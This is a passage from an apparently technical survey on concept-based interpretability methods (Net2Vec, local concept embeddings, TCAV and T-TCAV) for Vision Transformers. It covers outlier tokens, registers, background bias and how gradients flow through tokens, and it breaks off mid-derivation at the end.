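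Darcet and colleagues trained linear models to recover different kinds of information from ordinary and outlier tokens. From ordinary tokens, the models predicted the patch's exact position 41.7% of the time, with an average error of 0.79 patches. From outliers, they were right 22.8% of the time, with an average error of 5.09 patches. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but much better for identifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier that saw one ordinary token was 17.1% accurate, compared with 79.1% for one outlier and 87.3% for the class token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model learns to recognize patches with redundant content and reuses their tokens to store global information.

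*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) shows more directly that the model can hardly use a patch's content once its token becomes an outlier. The paper found that a few neurons determine where outliers form, and that editing them moves the outliers to any chosen patch. It tested this on photographs with a misleading word written over the object, an attack that often makes CLIP name the word instead of the object. Moving the outliers onto the text cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.5%, about the same as painting over the text (7.6%).

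### What an outlier does to a concept map

A cell's dot-product score grows with the length of the token as well as with its match to the concept:

s = v · z = ‖v‖ ‖z‖ cos θ

With a concept vector of length 1, an ordinary token of length 50 with a good match (cos θ = 0.6) scores 30, while an outlier of length 500 with a poor match (cos θ = 0.1) scores 50. If the outlier falls on a patch of empty sky and the heatmap scales its colours to the highest value, that patch becomes the brightest point and the real object drops to 60% brightness.

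Net2Vec's mask depends only on whether the score is positive, which limits the harm from outliers but doesn't remove it. Suppose an outlier token scores 50 and a neighbouring background token scores −5. When linear interpolation enlarges the grid, the score stays positive for ten elevenths of the distance from the outlier's cell centre to its neighbour's. A single outlier can therefore add much more than one cell to the predicted region.

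Clipping or normalising the scores only partly solves the problem of outlier tokens. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) builds concept maps for CNNs from a weighted sum of activation maps, then clips the values to a range taken from example images. On a ViT, clipping would stop an outlier from scoring far above the object, but the outlier could still get the maximum score. Rescaling every token vector to the same length doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an outlier that stores "this image contains a car" may match the concept "car" at any length, even if its own patch shows sky.

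Outliers could also distort the concept vector. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, note that high-norm tokens from different images point in almost the same direction before normalisation, because a few extreme dimensions dominate them. If the concept photographs have plainer backgrounds than the random ones, a vector based on average activations may partly separate images by their number of outliers. Analysts can check for this by comparing token norms in the two sets.

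### Supervised, CLIP and DINO-type models

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated Darcet and colleagues' tests on more models, including OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DeiT3 (which learns from class labels). In each model, they counted the 2% of tokens with the highest norms as outliers. The last two columns below show the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier that uses only one patch token as input.

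| Model | Training signal | Position, ordinary token | Position, outlier | Class, ordinary token | Class, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | images only | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2-S | images only | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| OpenCLIP-B | captions | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | class labels | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |

Ordinary tokens differ more between models than outlier tokens do. A token's position is far easier to predict in DINOv2, even though its grid has 1,369 cells and those of OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M have 196. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute this to a part of DINOv2's training in which the model predicts the content of hidden patches, which favours keeping local detail in the tokens. In DeiT3-M, the average position error was 4.29 patches, not much better than the 5.35 from always guessing the centre of the image.

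These comparisons are rough because the models differ in size, patch size and training data. DeiT3 also has an advantage in the class test because it trained on ImageNet labels. A concept map needs tokens that describe their patches, and a token can still do that after it has lost information about its position. Still, the pattern suggests more caution with the final patch tokens of supervised and CLIP models than with those of DINOv2.

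Model size does not reliably predict outliers. Among six DINOv2 sizes, Darcet and colleagues found outliers only in the three largest, but they also found them in base-size OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models. Baxevanakis and colleagues saw them in small models too, and OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. Neither study found any in the original DINO. In DINOv2-S, which has no visible outliers, the "top 2%" are the ordinary tokens with the largest norms, and they classify images hardly better than the others.

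Whether a patch's norm stands out also depends on the layer where it is measured. In DINOv2-L, Baxevanakis and colleagues saw patches that drew excessive attention from the class token without having unusually high norms at the output. Ma and colleagues report that norms in this model drop sharply in the final block. One block earlier, they measured an average norm of 523 for such patches and about 55 for the rest. A check for outliers in a concept map should therefore use norms from the layer that supplies the map.

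In Swin, by contrast, high-norm tokens cluster in meaningful regions, and in Swin-S they reconstructed pixels slightly better than ordinary tokens did. Deleting them automatically could therefore remove useful parts of a Swin concept map.

### Registers, trained or added later

Darcet and colleagues addressed this by giving the model somewhere else to store global information. They added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. They normally used four, which increased computation by less than 2%.

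They tested the effect with LOST, which finds objects by comparing patch features without using labels. On PASCAL VOC 2007, registers raised the share of images in which LOST correctly located an object from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2, and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III. For OpenCLIP, the share fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. LOST used OpenCLIP's value vectors, where outliers were not visible even without registers, although they were clearly visible in its keys and queries. So the choice of vector, discussed earlier, can determine whether a concept map shows outliers.

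Registers barely change ordinary tokens. In DINOv2, an ordinary token's exact position could be recovered from it 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with them, and pixel reconstruction changed just as little. Registers therefore fix the 2% of tokens that had lost their local content, but not the wider problem of token mixing.

Most published models have no registers, and retraining them is expensive. Jiang and colleagues add one to a finished model in three steps:

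1. They run a set of images through the model and find the neurons with the highest average activation at outlier positions. For OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 they use ten.
2. They append an extra token, initially all zeros, to the input.
3. During each run, they copy each neuron's highest activation to the extra token and set that neuron to zero everywhere else.

With DINOv2, this raised LOST's score on VOC 2007 from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. With OpenCLIP, the score again hardly changed. The model needs the outliers, though. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the activations instead of moving them, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%.

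However, clean maps can mislead. Lappe and Giese examined DINOv2 models with registers and restricted the last attention layer so that the class token could attend to only the patches or only the registers. In the two smaller models, the patch-only output was almost the same as the full output. In the large and giant models, it diverged from the full output, and in the giant model the register-only output was closer. For one image, the patch-only and full outputs had a cosine similarity of −0.01, so they were essentially unrelated. A concept map from such a model may correctly show where the patch tokens contain a concept, while the final prediction depends mainly on the registers.

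### Stopping patches from reading the class token

Ma and colleagues looked for the cause of the outliers in DINOv2-L, using 100 photographs from VOC 2007. The affected background patches first attended unusually strongly to the class token, with attention peaking at 0.40 in block 15. Their norms rose sharply from around block 17, and the class token's attention began to concentrate on them in blocks 18 to 20. To test whether the first step causes the others, Ma and colleagues capped the attention from patches to the class token. Lower caps produced smaller outliers, and removing this attention entirely cut their average norm from 523 to 124. That is still more than twice the norm of ordinary tokens, so attention to the class token is a major cause but not the only one. This result is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding, since the neurons they identified may carry out a later step.

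Blocking this route requires no training. Ma and colleagues tested it on OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 by comparing each patch token with the embeddings of class names and labelling the patch with the best match. This resembles a concept map whose concept vectors come from text. Blocking the route raised mean IoU on VOC 2012 from 33.4% to 40.5%, compared with 35.1% for Jiang and colleagues' added register. Fine-tuning with a penalty on extreme attention to the class token raised it to 45.1%, though some of that gain may come from the extra training. The fine-tuned model reached only 7.5% on street scenes from Cityscapes, so CLIP's patch tokens have other weaknesses as localisers.

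A concept map from an edited model describes the edited model. The edit may be harmless, but analysts need to check that predictions stay the same. In Ghiasi and colleagues' supervised ViT, a related change, keeping the class token out of the first 11 blocks, lowered accuracy by almost six points.

### Earlier layers, and models that keep patches separate

The simplest remedy is to take tokens from an earlier layer, which leaves the model unchanged. This avoids the uniform last layer and the drop in segmentation quality that tends to occur in late layers. To avoid outliers as well, the layer must come before they form. They appear after the sixth of 12 layers in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 but only around block 17 of 24 in DINOv2-L, so no single depth suits all models. If the layer is too early, object concepts are harder to find because the features mostly represent colours, lines and simple patterns.

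A stricter solution is to build a model whose patch tokens cannot mix. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, propose the Hindered Transformer (HiT), which splits each block into two separate updates:

class token: c(l+1) = c(l) + attention(c(l), patches(l))

patch token: zᵢ(l+1) = zᵢ(l) + MLP(zᵢ(l))

Patch tokens don't attend to each other or to the class token, so each one depends only on its own pixels and position. The class token attends to the patches but skips the MLP, so its final value is the sum of what every patch added in every layer. Applying the linear classifier to each patch's share of that sum gives a heatmap whose values add up to the class score.

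The sum is exact, but the shares are not independent, because softmax sets each patch's weight relative to all the others and changing one patch alters the shares of the rest. HiT also averages 2 × 2 groups of tokens in deeper layers to give them more context, and its heatmap then divides each group's credit equally among the four. Jeanneret and colleagues call the loss of accuracy a reasonable trade-off. Concept maps have a further problem, since before any pooling, "car" would have to be detectable in a token computed from a single patch. HiT also has to be trained from scratch, so it cannot explain an existing ViT.

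Sinha, Xiong and Zhang, in *ASCENT-ViT*, keep the ordinary ViT and train a new classification head on top. A small CNN extracts features at several scales, and an attention module adds them to the patch tokens. A second module computes an attention matrix A between patches and concepts, and the class prediction comes from this matrix. Where people have marked the locations of concepts, as in a dataset of bird photographs, training penalises the distance between A and the marked locations H:

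loss = classification loss + λ ‖A − H‖

Sinha and colleagues report better predictions and better concept alignment than earlier attention-based concept modules across seven transformer architectures. This part of the training needs location labels, which are expensive to collect. For the animal photographs in another dataset, they used a segmentation model to mark ten concepts. The penalty applies only to the match between tokens and concepts, so the ViT underneath can still mix its tokens. A token may therefore match the right concept in the right place because of evidence from another patch.

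## How well does Net2Vec find concepts in pseudo-activation maps?

Net2Vec works about as well on a Vision Transformer's pseudo-activation maps as on a convolutional network's (CNN's) activation maps. In the most direct comparison, it reached a mean IoU of 0.53 on common objects at the best layer of both ViT-B/16 and the CNN EfficientNet. The transformer results are weaker when the concept vector is limited to a few dimensions, and all the results depend on the layer, the object's size and its background.

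### Six networks on the same photographs

*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* compares three CNNs and three transformers using the same procedure. The CNNs MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are classifiers trained on ImageNet. The CNN YOLOv5 and the transformer DETR are object detectors trained on MS COCO.

Mikriukov and colleagues chose 19 concepts from COCO's validation photographs, all people, vehicles or animals, with 3,212 masks in 2,382 images. They compared methods at a middle, a deep and the last layer of each network. In ViT, these are blocks 4, 8 and 12. In DETR, they are a layer of the convolutional backbone and the second and sixth encoder blocks. The table gives the mean IoU at the three depths. Its last column gives results for a method, explained below, that fits a separate vector to each image.

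| Network | Net2Vec | Net2Vec-16 | Best single filter | One vector per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.42, 0.53, 0.52 | 0.19, 0.21, 0.24 | 0.22, 0.20, 0.23 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.52 |
| Swin-T | –, 0.33, 0.54 | –, 0.23, 0.23 | –, 0.19, 0.20 | –, 0.61, 0.55 |
| DETR | 0.45, 0.56, 0.59 | 0.21, 0.33, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.19, 0.22 | 0.75, 0.68, 0.64 |
| EfficientNet | 0.40, 0.50, 0.53 | 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.65, 0.61, 0.54 |
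| MobileNetV3 | 0.35, 0.37, 0.48 | 0.27, 0.28, 0.32 | 0.15, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.63, 0.64, 0.67 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.34, 0.37, 0.29 | 0.18, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.69, 0.63, 0.63 |

ViT and EfficientNet are within 0.03 of each other at every depth. DETR does best, perhaps because it was trained to detect these categories, although YOLOv5 was too and did no better than ViT. With only one model per architecture, the table can't show how much of the difference is due to architecture rather than size or training. For example, ViT-B/16 has 86.6 million parameters, about 16 times as many as EfficientNet.

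Vehicles were the hardest group. In ViT's eighth block, Net2Vec scored 0.45 on vehicles, 0.56 on people and 0.63 on animals. Vehicles also account for half of the masks. The averages seem to give each image equal weight, so a tiny, distant car counts as much as a bus that fills the picture. Fong and Vedaldi instead calculated their scores from the pooled pixels of all images, so their results for older CNNs are not comparable with these. They also tested Net2Vec on images held out of training. Mikriukov and colleagues describe no such split, and their averages cover all 3,212 masks, so their Net2Vec scores may be somewhat too high.

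Newer linear tests on ViT-B/16 report much lower scores, but on a harder task. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) trained one linear layer on frozen patch tokens from three models to assign a class to every cell of the 14 × 14 grid. Mean IoU was 19–23% on the scene dataset ADE20K and 29–31% on COCO-Stuff, depending on how the model was trained. The linear layer has to choose among many classes for each cell, whereas Net2Vec only has to separate one concept from everything else in images that contain it.

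### Are concepts spread over more dimensions in a transformer?

Net2Vec-16 keeps the 16 largest weights of the concept vector and sets the rest to zero. Sixteen filters had worked best for objects in AlexNet. In ViT, 16 dimensions do no better than the best single dimension. In the fourth block, they reach an IoU of 0.19, compared with 0.22 for the single dimension. They never reach half of the full vector's IoU, whereas 16 filters in EfficientNet retain between 58% and 75% of it.

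This suggests that ViT spreads each concept over many dimensions, though much of the contrast could arise because ViT's layers are wider. A ViT token has 768 dimensions, while EfficientNet's three tested layers have 112, 192 and 320 channels. If the weights of a concept vector were random draws from a Gaussian distribution, the 16 largest would hold about 54% of the vector's squared length in a layer with 112 channels, but only 15% in one with 768. Keeping only those 16 weights in the wider layer would turn the vector about 67° away from its original direction. DETR's middle layer, which is convolutional but very wide, fits this explanation, since 16 of its filters retain only 47% of the full score.

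The shortcut also puts the 16 dimensions at a disadvantage. Fong and Vedaldi selected the filters with the largest weights and then trained new weights for them. Mikriukov and colleagues describe only setting the other weights to zero, which leaves 16 weights that were trained to work with the 752 removed. Retraining the 16 might improve the results considerably. The results show that one shouldn't expect to identify a concept from a handful of ViT's dimensions, but they don't measure how many dimensions are needed.

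The single-filter scores also need a baseline, because a mask that covers the whole picture has an IoU equal to the share of the picture that the concept fills. If the objects filled a fifth of each image on average, such a mask would score 0.20, the same as ViT's best single dimensions. Mikriukov and colleagues don't report this baseline. They also include every cell that has a positive value, without Network Dissection's 0.5% cut-off, so the single-filter masks can be very large.

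### One vector per image

The main proposal of *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* is to fit a separate concept vector to every image. With L(v; x) as the segmentation loss of vector v on image x, the two methods are:

Net2Vec: v = argmin Σₓ L(v; x)

local concept embedding: vₓ = argmin L(vₓ; x)

Net2Vec trains one vector to separate a concept, such as cars, from the background in any image. A local concept embedding (LoCE) separates the cars in one image from the rest of that image, so it also depends on the cars' surroundings. Computing a LoCE for each image makes it possible to study how a concept's vectors are distributed, which a single vector can't show.

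Each LoCE is scored on the image that supplied its training mask, so the score doesn't measure performance on new images. Mikriukov and colleagues present it as the most that any average of these vectors could achieve. In principle, it is also an upper bound for Net2Vec, because the best possible vector for an image must have at least as high an IoU on that image as Net2Vec's shared vector. In practice, the LoCE fit minimises a different loss rather than maximising IoU directly, and it sometimes fails. In ViT's last block, both methods score 0.52, and on animals Net2Vec scores slightly higher, at 0.62 against 0.60.

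A high ceiling is also weak evidence that ViT encodes the concept. One image supplies 196 patch tokens, and the vector has 768 weights. If the tokens are linearly independent, then for any labels yᵢ there is a vector v that satisfies

v · zᵢ = yᵢ for every patch i

A vector that fits therefore exists for any pattern of patches, even a random one. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is too simple to overfit to a single image, but this one can because it has almost four times as many weights as there are tokens. The scores stay below 1 partly because the fit stops after 50 steps and partly because a coarse grid can't follow an object's outline. Fitting vectors to shuffled masks would show how much of the 0.66 score in ViT's fourth block is due to the concept, but the paper doesn't include this control. Net2Vec is much less prone to overfitting, since the 500 masks of people alone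 provide 98,000 tokens.

Results on other datasets also show that the ceiling depends little on whether the network has learned the concept. Mikriukov and colleagues fitted LoCEs to the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation set and to 165 photographs of capybaras, an animal absent from all the networks' training data. In ViT's fourth block, the mean IoU was 0.66 on COCO, 0.73 on VOC and 0.86 on the capybaras. The capybara photographs are mostly simple close-ups, and the fit only has to separate an animal from the water or grass around it. The other methods in the table were tested only on COCO.

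Averaging the local vectors gives a concept vector that can be used on new images. On ViT, the average over all images of a concept scores 0.18, 0.29 and 0.26, far below Net2Vec. Averaging within clusters of similar vectors raises the scores to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.43, but these scores use the best-matching cluster for each image, while Net2Vec uses the same vector for every image. Mikriukov and colleagues call the clustered version comparable to Net2Vec or slightly better. For ViT, this is true in the fourth block but not in the last, where the clustered version scores 0.09 lower.

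### Near cars, distant cars and surfers

The clusters are more informative than the scores. Mikriukov and colleagues grouped the vectors for "car" by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, and chose by hand when to stop merging. The vectors from DETR and YOLOv5 formed three groups, for near, mid-distance and distant cars. Those from the four classifiers, including ViT and Swin, formed only the first two. A likely reason is that ImageNet photographs usually show one large object, so classifying them rarely requires representing a car that is a few pixels wide. The coarse grids of late layers would make such cars hard to find anyway.

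Vectors for "person" formed groups by distance and activity, such as tennis, skiing and surfing. Since each vector contrasts a person with the surroundings, some of these groups probably reflect snow and water as much as people. Vectors for "car", "bus" and "truck" overlapped, partly because the same vehicle sometimes has two labels in COCO and partly because "truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers.

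Sub-concepts do not always appear. In *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), Paulke, Hansen and colleagues applied the method to convolutional encoders trained without labels on street scenes from Cityscapes. They found no distinct sub-concepts for any of five concepts, including "car", though the smaller images (128 × 256 pixels) may have hidden differences between near and distant cars. The encoder with the best-separated concepts also gave the best segmentation after further training, but they compared only three training methods.

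A little noise should change the vectors completely if they only reflect accidents of the fit. Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to 950 photographs, fitted new vectors to the same masks and correlated them with the old ones. With Gaussian noise at 10% of the pixel range, the correlations in ViT were 0.85, 0.79 and 0.84 at the three depths, higher than in any other network. EfficientNet had 0.69, 0.65 and 0.62, and Swin's last layer had only 0.47. Replacing 1% of pixels with black or white gave a similar ranking, with ViT between 0.75 and 0.82 and DETR's second encoder block at 0.40. Mikriukov and colleagues call the vectors consistently robust, which is fair for ViT but generous for Swin and DETR. They also don't report how strongly the vectors of two unrelated images correlate, so it is hard to judge how good 0.85 is.

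### Why some fits fail

LoCEs did worst in the first Swin layer tested, with a mean IoU of 0.03 on COCO. In the software library Mikriukov and colleagues used, this layer is the patch embedding, a linear projection of each 4 × 4 pixel square, so a fit can use only colours and tiny edges. The layer comes before any attention, so the attention windows they blame can't explain this score. The first ViT layer they tested comes after two blocks of global attention, which makes the difference between the two models look larger than it is.

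The fit itself also accounts for some of the problem. On the 950 photographs used to tune the method, starting every weight at one instead of zero raised this layer's mean IoU from 0.02 to 0.18, although zero was usually the better start elsewhere. In Swin, the score was 0.37 at the end of the first stage, 0.31 at the end of the second and 0.61 by the third. Windows are a more plausible cause of the low scores in the first two stages, although finer masks removed most of the failures in the second, as discussed earlier.

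ViT's LoCE scores, by contrast, stay between 0.63 and 0.66 up to the eighth block, then fall to 0.59 in the tenth and 0.52 in the twelfth. Failed fits, those with an IoU of zero, explain about a third of the decline. On the 950 photographs, their share rose from 1.7% in the fourth block to 10.2% in the twelfth, while the mean score fell from 0.69 to 0.55. Without them, the mean would have fallen from about 0.70 to about 0.61.

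Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that classification does little to make the last layers preserve locations, and that training on large objects makes these layers insensitive to small ones. The nearly uniform activations that Ghiasi and colleagues saw in ViT's last layer are consistent with this explanation. Such uniformity would also slow the fit, since separating two similar tokens takes large weights. However, Net2Vec's score falls only from 0.53 to 0.52 between the eighth and twelfth blocks.

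Concepts are easier to tell apart in deeper layers, although their outlines are harder to recover. When Mikriukov and colleagues searched for the nearest neighbours of each local vector, the precision of the top five results in ViT rose from 0.28 in the fourth block to 0.41 in the eighth and 0.56 in the twelfth.

The more recent *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) found that segmentation from patch tokens most often peaks in intermediate layers across model families, which supports choosing a layer before the last. Whole tokens also gave better segmentation than keys and other vectors in every model except one large masked autoencoder. This favours using whole tokens for Net2Vec, which is also simpler, although Kaltampanidis and colleagues found a slight advantage for keys in the last block of two models.

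*Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction* (2026) reports that shallow layers locate objects better but segment them worse, because segmentation requires tokens to carry meaning as well as position. Multi-class segmentation declined in the final layers, but attaching the class token to every patch token largely reversed this. The class token is the same for every patch in an image, so it can help identify which classes are present but not where they are. Some of the decline may therefore have little to do with location and need not affect Net2Vec.

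Other failures come from the data. Some objects are so small that their masks vanish when resized, and some labels are wrong. Searching for local vectors that lie far from the rest of their concept can reveal such cases. For capybaras, this search found a mask that traced the animal's outline but left the inside empty.

### What happens when the background changes

A concept vector can score well for the wrong reason. If most training photographs of cows show grass, the fit may use grass as evidence for "cow", and test photographs with the same grass won't reveal it. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* tested this by cutting objects out of their photographs and changing everything behind them. The study covered 50 concepts from a segmented subset of ImageNet and 20 from PASCAL VOC, in the six networks above and VGG16. It used three kinds of background:

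- a photograph of a real scene from the Places205 collection;
- a patchwork of eight irregular cells, each filled with a piece of a scene;
- an artificial scene, such as a desert or a jungle, from a text-to-image model.

To measure bias, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues trained concept vectors on ordinary photographs and tested them on objects pasted into ten groups of real scenes. The table gives the change in Net2Vec's IoU relative to a random mixture of scenes, averaged over the late layers of all seven networks. The "Machinery" group consists of engine rooms.

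| Concept | Field | Indoors | Machinery | Road | Original background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | +14.8% | −22.8% | −32.5% | −4.9% | +12.2% |
| Cow | +8.8% | −19.1% | −17.9% | +0.2% | +14.7% |
| Cat | −1.9% | +8.4% | −0.3% | +2.1% | +10.6% |
| African elephant | +5.5% | −12.6% | −15.8% | −2.2% | +10.4% |
| Ballpoint pen | +10.3% | −17.9% | −32.0% | −8.7% | +18.8% |

These are relative changes, so a drop of 32.5% would take an IoU of 0.60 to about 0.41. Nearly every concept was hard to find in engine rooms, and most were easy to find in fields, probably because any object is easier to separate from a plain background. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues instead take the gains for animals and furniture in fields as a sign that the vectors rely on the background. But ballpoint pens, which have no natural link to fields, gain even more there than cows do. The results for cats are better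 evidence of bias, since cats gain indoors, where most other concepts lose.

The paper's most prominent warning is that concept vectors may miss wild animals on roads, which would matter for automated driving, but its results give this example little support. On road scenes, the IoU changed by −2.2% for elephants, −0.9% for red foxes and +0.7% for wild boar. It fell by 9.7% for street signs, even though they belong on roads. Some of that drop may come from real signs in the pasted scenes, which a correct vector would mark and the test would count as errors. The researchers discarded scenes in which a ViT classifier listed the concept among its top five guesses, but they acknowledge that this filter is imperfect.

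The trends were similar in all seven networks, so there is no sign that transformers are more or less prone to background bias than CNNs. This is a weak test of the difference, because the detailed results are averaged over all the networks. Self-attention could make ViT more sensitive, since a new background can change the object's own tokens. Checking this would require separate results for each network.

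Vectors trained on randomised backgrounds did better on new backgrounds and performed as well, or nearly as well, on the original photographs. Using more than one altered copy of each training image gave no clear further benefit, and neither did patchwork backgrounds. "Cow", "dog" and "dining table" were among the concepts that improved most. However, both the training and the test images contained cut-out objects, so some of the gain may come from learning to detect pasted edges.

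Averaged local vectors also did slightly better than Net2Vec in this study, with a mean IoU of 0.48 against 0.45 in late layers, though they had done much worse in earlier experiments on COCO. The newer experiments used cross-entropy, a more stable loss, and many of the images came from ImageNet, where objects tend to be large. The ranking of these methods therefore depends on the loss and the images as well as the network.

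Randomised training can also help locate the source of a bias. If it removes a drop in IoU, the bias probably came from the concept photographs. If the drop remains, the network's features may mix object and background, or the concept may be hard to find against that background. Better training photographs correct only the concept vector, and Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues leave open whether the backgrounds that bias the vector also cause the network to make mistakes.

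## How is TCAV computed when the layer is a list of tokens?

Running TCAV on a Vision Transformer requires choosing which tokens to learn the concept vector from and which tokens' gradients to use. This choice changes what the score measures, and some combinations ignore the patches. There is little established practice to follow. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) still describes TCAV as mostly used on convolutional networks, and the studies that apply it to ViTs differ in how they treat the tokens.

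### Four ways to use the tokens

The table compares the main options for ViT-B/16. As before, h is the part of the network that turns a layer's activations into a class score. Its input is now a list of tokens z₁ to z_N, and ∇ᵢh is the gradient with respect to token i.

| Source of the vector | Length | Sensitivity for one image | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 768 | ∇h · v, for the class token | Concept information that the class token has already collected |
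| Mean of the patch tokens | 768 | Σᵢ ∇ᵢh · v | A concept anywhere in the image, if it covers enough patches |
| All tokens concatenated | 151,296 | Σᵢ ∇ᵢh · vᵢ | A concept at the positions where the concept images show it |
| Each token separately, with one shared vector | 768 | ∇ᵢh · v for each token, then the sum | A concept at any position, and the tokens through which it affects the class score |

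The class token is the simplest choice, since there is one per image and the prediction comes from it. But it is of little use for studying early layers. Before the first block, it is the same learned vector for every image, so no classifier could use it to tell striped images from random ones. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the patch tokens can hold most of the evidence for the class up to the last block. The patches can therefore carry a concept that matters to the prediction before it is detectable in the class token.

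Averaging the patch tokens avoids this problem but dilutes the signal from small objects. A concept that appears in 4 of the 196 patches accounts for only 2% of the average. The later blocks also don't take the average as input, so the model's output has no gradient with respect to it, and the analyst has to add up the gradients for the separate tokens.

Concatenating the tokens is closest to the original method of Kim and colleagues. The linear classifier then has 151,296 weights, so with only a few hundred images it can separate almost any two sets. It also learns different weights for each position. If every photograph in the "wheel" set shows wheels near the bottom, the weights for the top of the image reflect whatever else appeared there. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) identifies such spatial dependence as a general property that CAVs can have.

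Training a shared vector uses every token as a separate example. Without masks, each token takes the label of its whole image. This works well for close-ups of striped fabric, but in a photograph of a husky, the tokens that show snow also get the label "husky". An analyst who has masks could use a Net2Vec vector instead.

Averaging each image's tokens first generally gives a different vector from pooling all the tokens when the analyst trains a classifier to find the vector. The two vectors are identical when the analyst instead subtracts the average activation of the random images from that of the concept images, because every image has the same number of tokens.

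### Which tokens have a gradient?

In a ViT that predicts from the class token, the score of class k after the last block is

score = wₖ · norm(z_CLS) + bₖ

No patch token appears in this formula, so the gradient with respect to every patch token in that layer is zero:

∇ᵢh = 0 for every patch i

A concept vector learned from these patch tokens therefore has zero sensitivity for every image. The TCAV score counts only positive sensitivities, so it is 0. This score gives no evidence about the concept's effect, although it looks like strong evidence that the concept lowers the class score. With concatenated tokens, only the 768 weights for the class token, about 0.5% of the vector, affect the result.

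One block earlier, the patch tokens do have gradients, because the final attention step still carries information from them to the class token.

The class token has a different problem at the very end of the network. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that TCAV breaks down when the rest of the network is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. If h(a) = w · a + b, the gradient is w for every image, and so

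S(x) = w · v for every x

The score must be 1 or 0, because either all images have positive sensitivity or none do. In a ViT, this applies to the class token after the final normalisation. Before that step, intermediate scores are possible because normalisation divides each token by its own spread, which makes the gradient depend on the image.

Aslam and colleagues use this to estimate the TCAV scores of the last few layers from a single dot product in the penultimate layer. They tested the method on three CNNs and RoBERTa, a text transformer, but not on a ViT.

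### Moving all tokens at once

Summing the sensitivities of separate tokens may look arbitrary, but for a shared vector the sum has a clear meaning. Move every token by the same small step ε along v. By the chain rule, each token contributes its gradient times its rate of movement:

d/dε h(z₁ + εv, …, z_N + εv) at ε = 0 equals Σᵢ ∇ᵢh · v

The sum is therefore the ordinary concept sensitivity when the whole image becomes slightly more "striped" at once. A concatenated concept vector that repeats v at every position would give the same sensitivity.

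Now let token i move by εaᵢv instead, where aᵢ is a weight for that token:

d/dε h(z₁ + εa₁v, …, z_N + εa_Nv) at ε = 0 equals Σᵢ aᵢ (∇ᵢh · v)

If aᵢ is the attention that token i receives, weighting by aᵢ changes how far each token moves. The weighted and unweighted sums are both correct derivatives, but for different changes to the layer.

### T-TCAV

Eggen and colleagues use this weighted sum in T-TCAV, a token-level version of TCAV that they introduced in August 2025. They train a logistic regression classifier on the tokens and use its unit normal vector as v. The sensitivity of token i is

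Sᵢ(x) = āᵢ (∇ᵢh · v)

where āᵢ is the attention weight from the class token to token i, averaged over the layer's heads. The score for an image is the mean over all N tokens:

S(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ(x)

As in TCAV, the final score is the fraction of a class's images for which S(x) is positive.

A four-token example shows what the weights can do:

| Token | Sensitivity | Attention | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
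| 1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.07 |

This image counts as evidence that the concept raises the class score when attention is left out, but as evidence against it when attention is included, because token 1 then dominates. This would be a problem if token 1 were one of the background outliers described earlier, which receive much of the class token's attention in some models.

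Eggen and colleagues chose the class token's attention because attention and concept sensitivity change in opposite ways with depth. In early layers, the class token attends almost equally to all patches, while concept sensitivity varies widely between tokens. In deeper layers, attention concentrates on a few tokens and sensitivity becomes more uniform. They suggest that self-attention has by then spread the concept information across the image, so sensitivity alone no longer identifies the relevant tokens, but attention can help do so.

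The suggestion fits the evidence for token mixing, but the measurement doesn't establish it. Sensitivity depends on the gradient and the concept vector, and it measures how the output responds to a token, not what the token contains. Patch tokens also have fewer remaining routes to the output in deeper layers, so their gradients may shrink. This would also lower the variance, unless the values were rescaled separately in each layer.

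The argument also works better for heatmaps than for the score. If every token has the same sensitivity s, the weighted sum is s times the total attention, which has the same sign as s, so the image's vote cannot change. Attention weights are never negative, so they can flip a vote only when some tokens have positive sensitivity and others negative. The correction was motivated by uniform sensitivity, but that is when it affects the score least, unless the common value is close to zero.

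In the last block, the weighting also counts attention twice. Take a single head, and let uⱼ be the value vector of token j. The class token receives o = Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ. Changing patch token i affects o in two ways:

- through its value, by aᵢ times the change in uᵢ;
- through its key, by aᵢ(uᵢ − o) times the change in its match with the class token's query.

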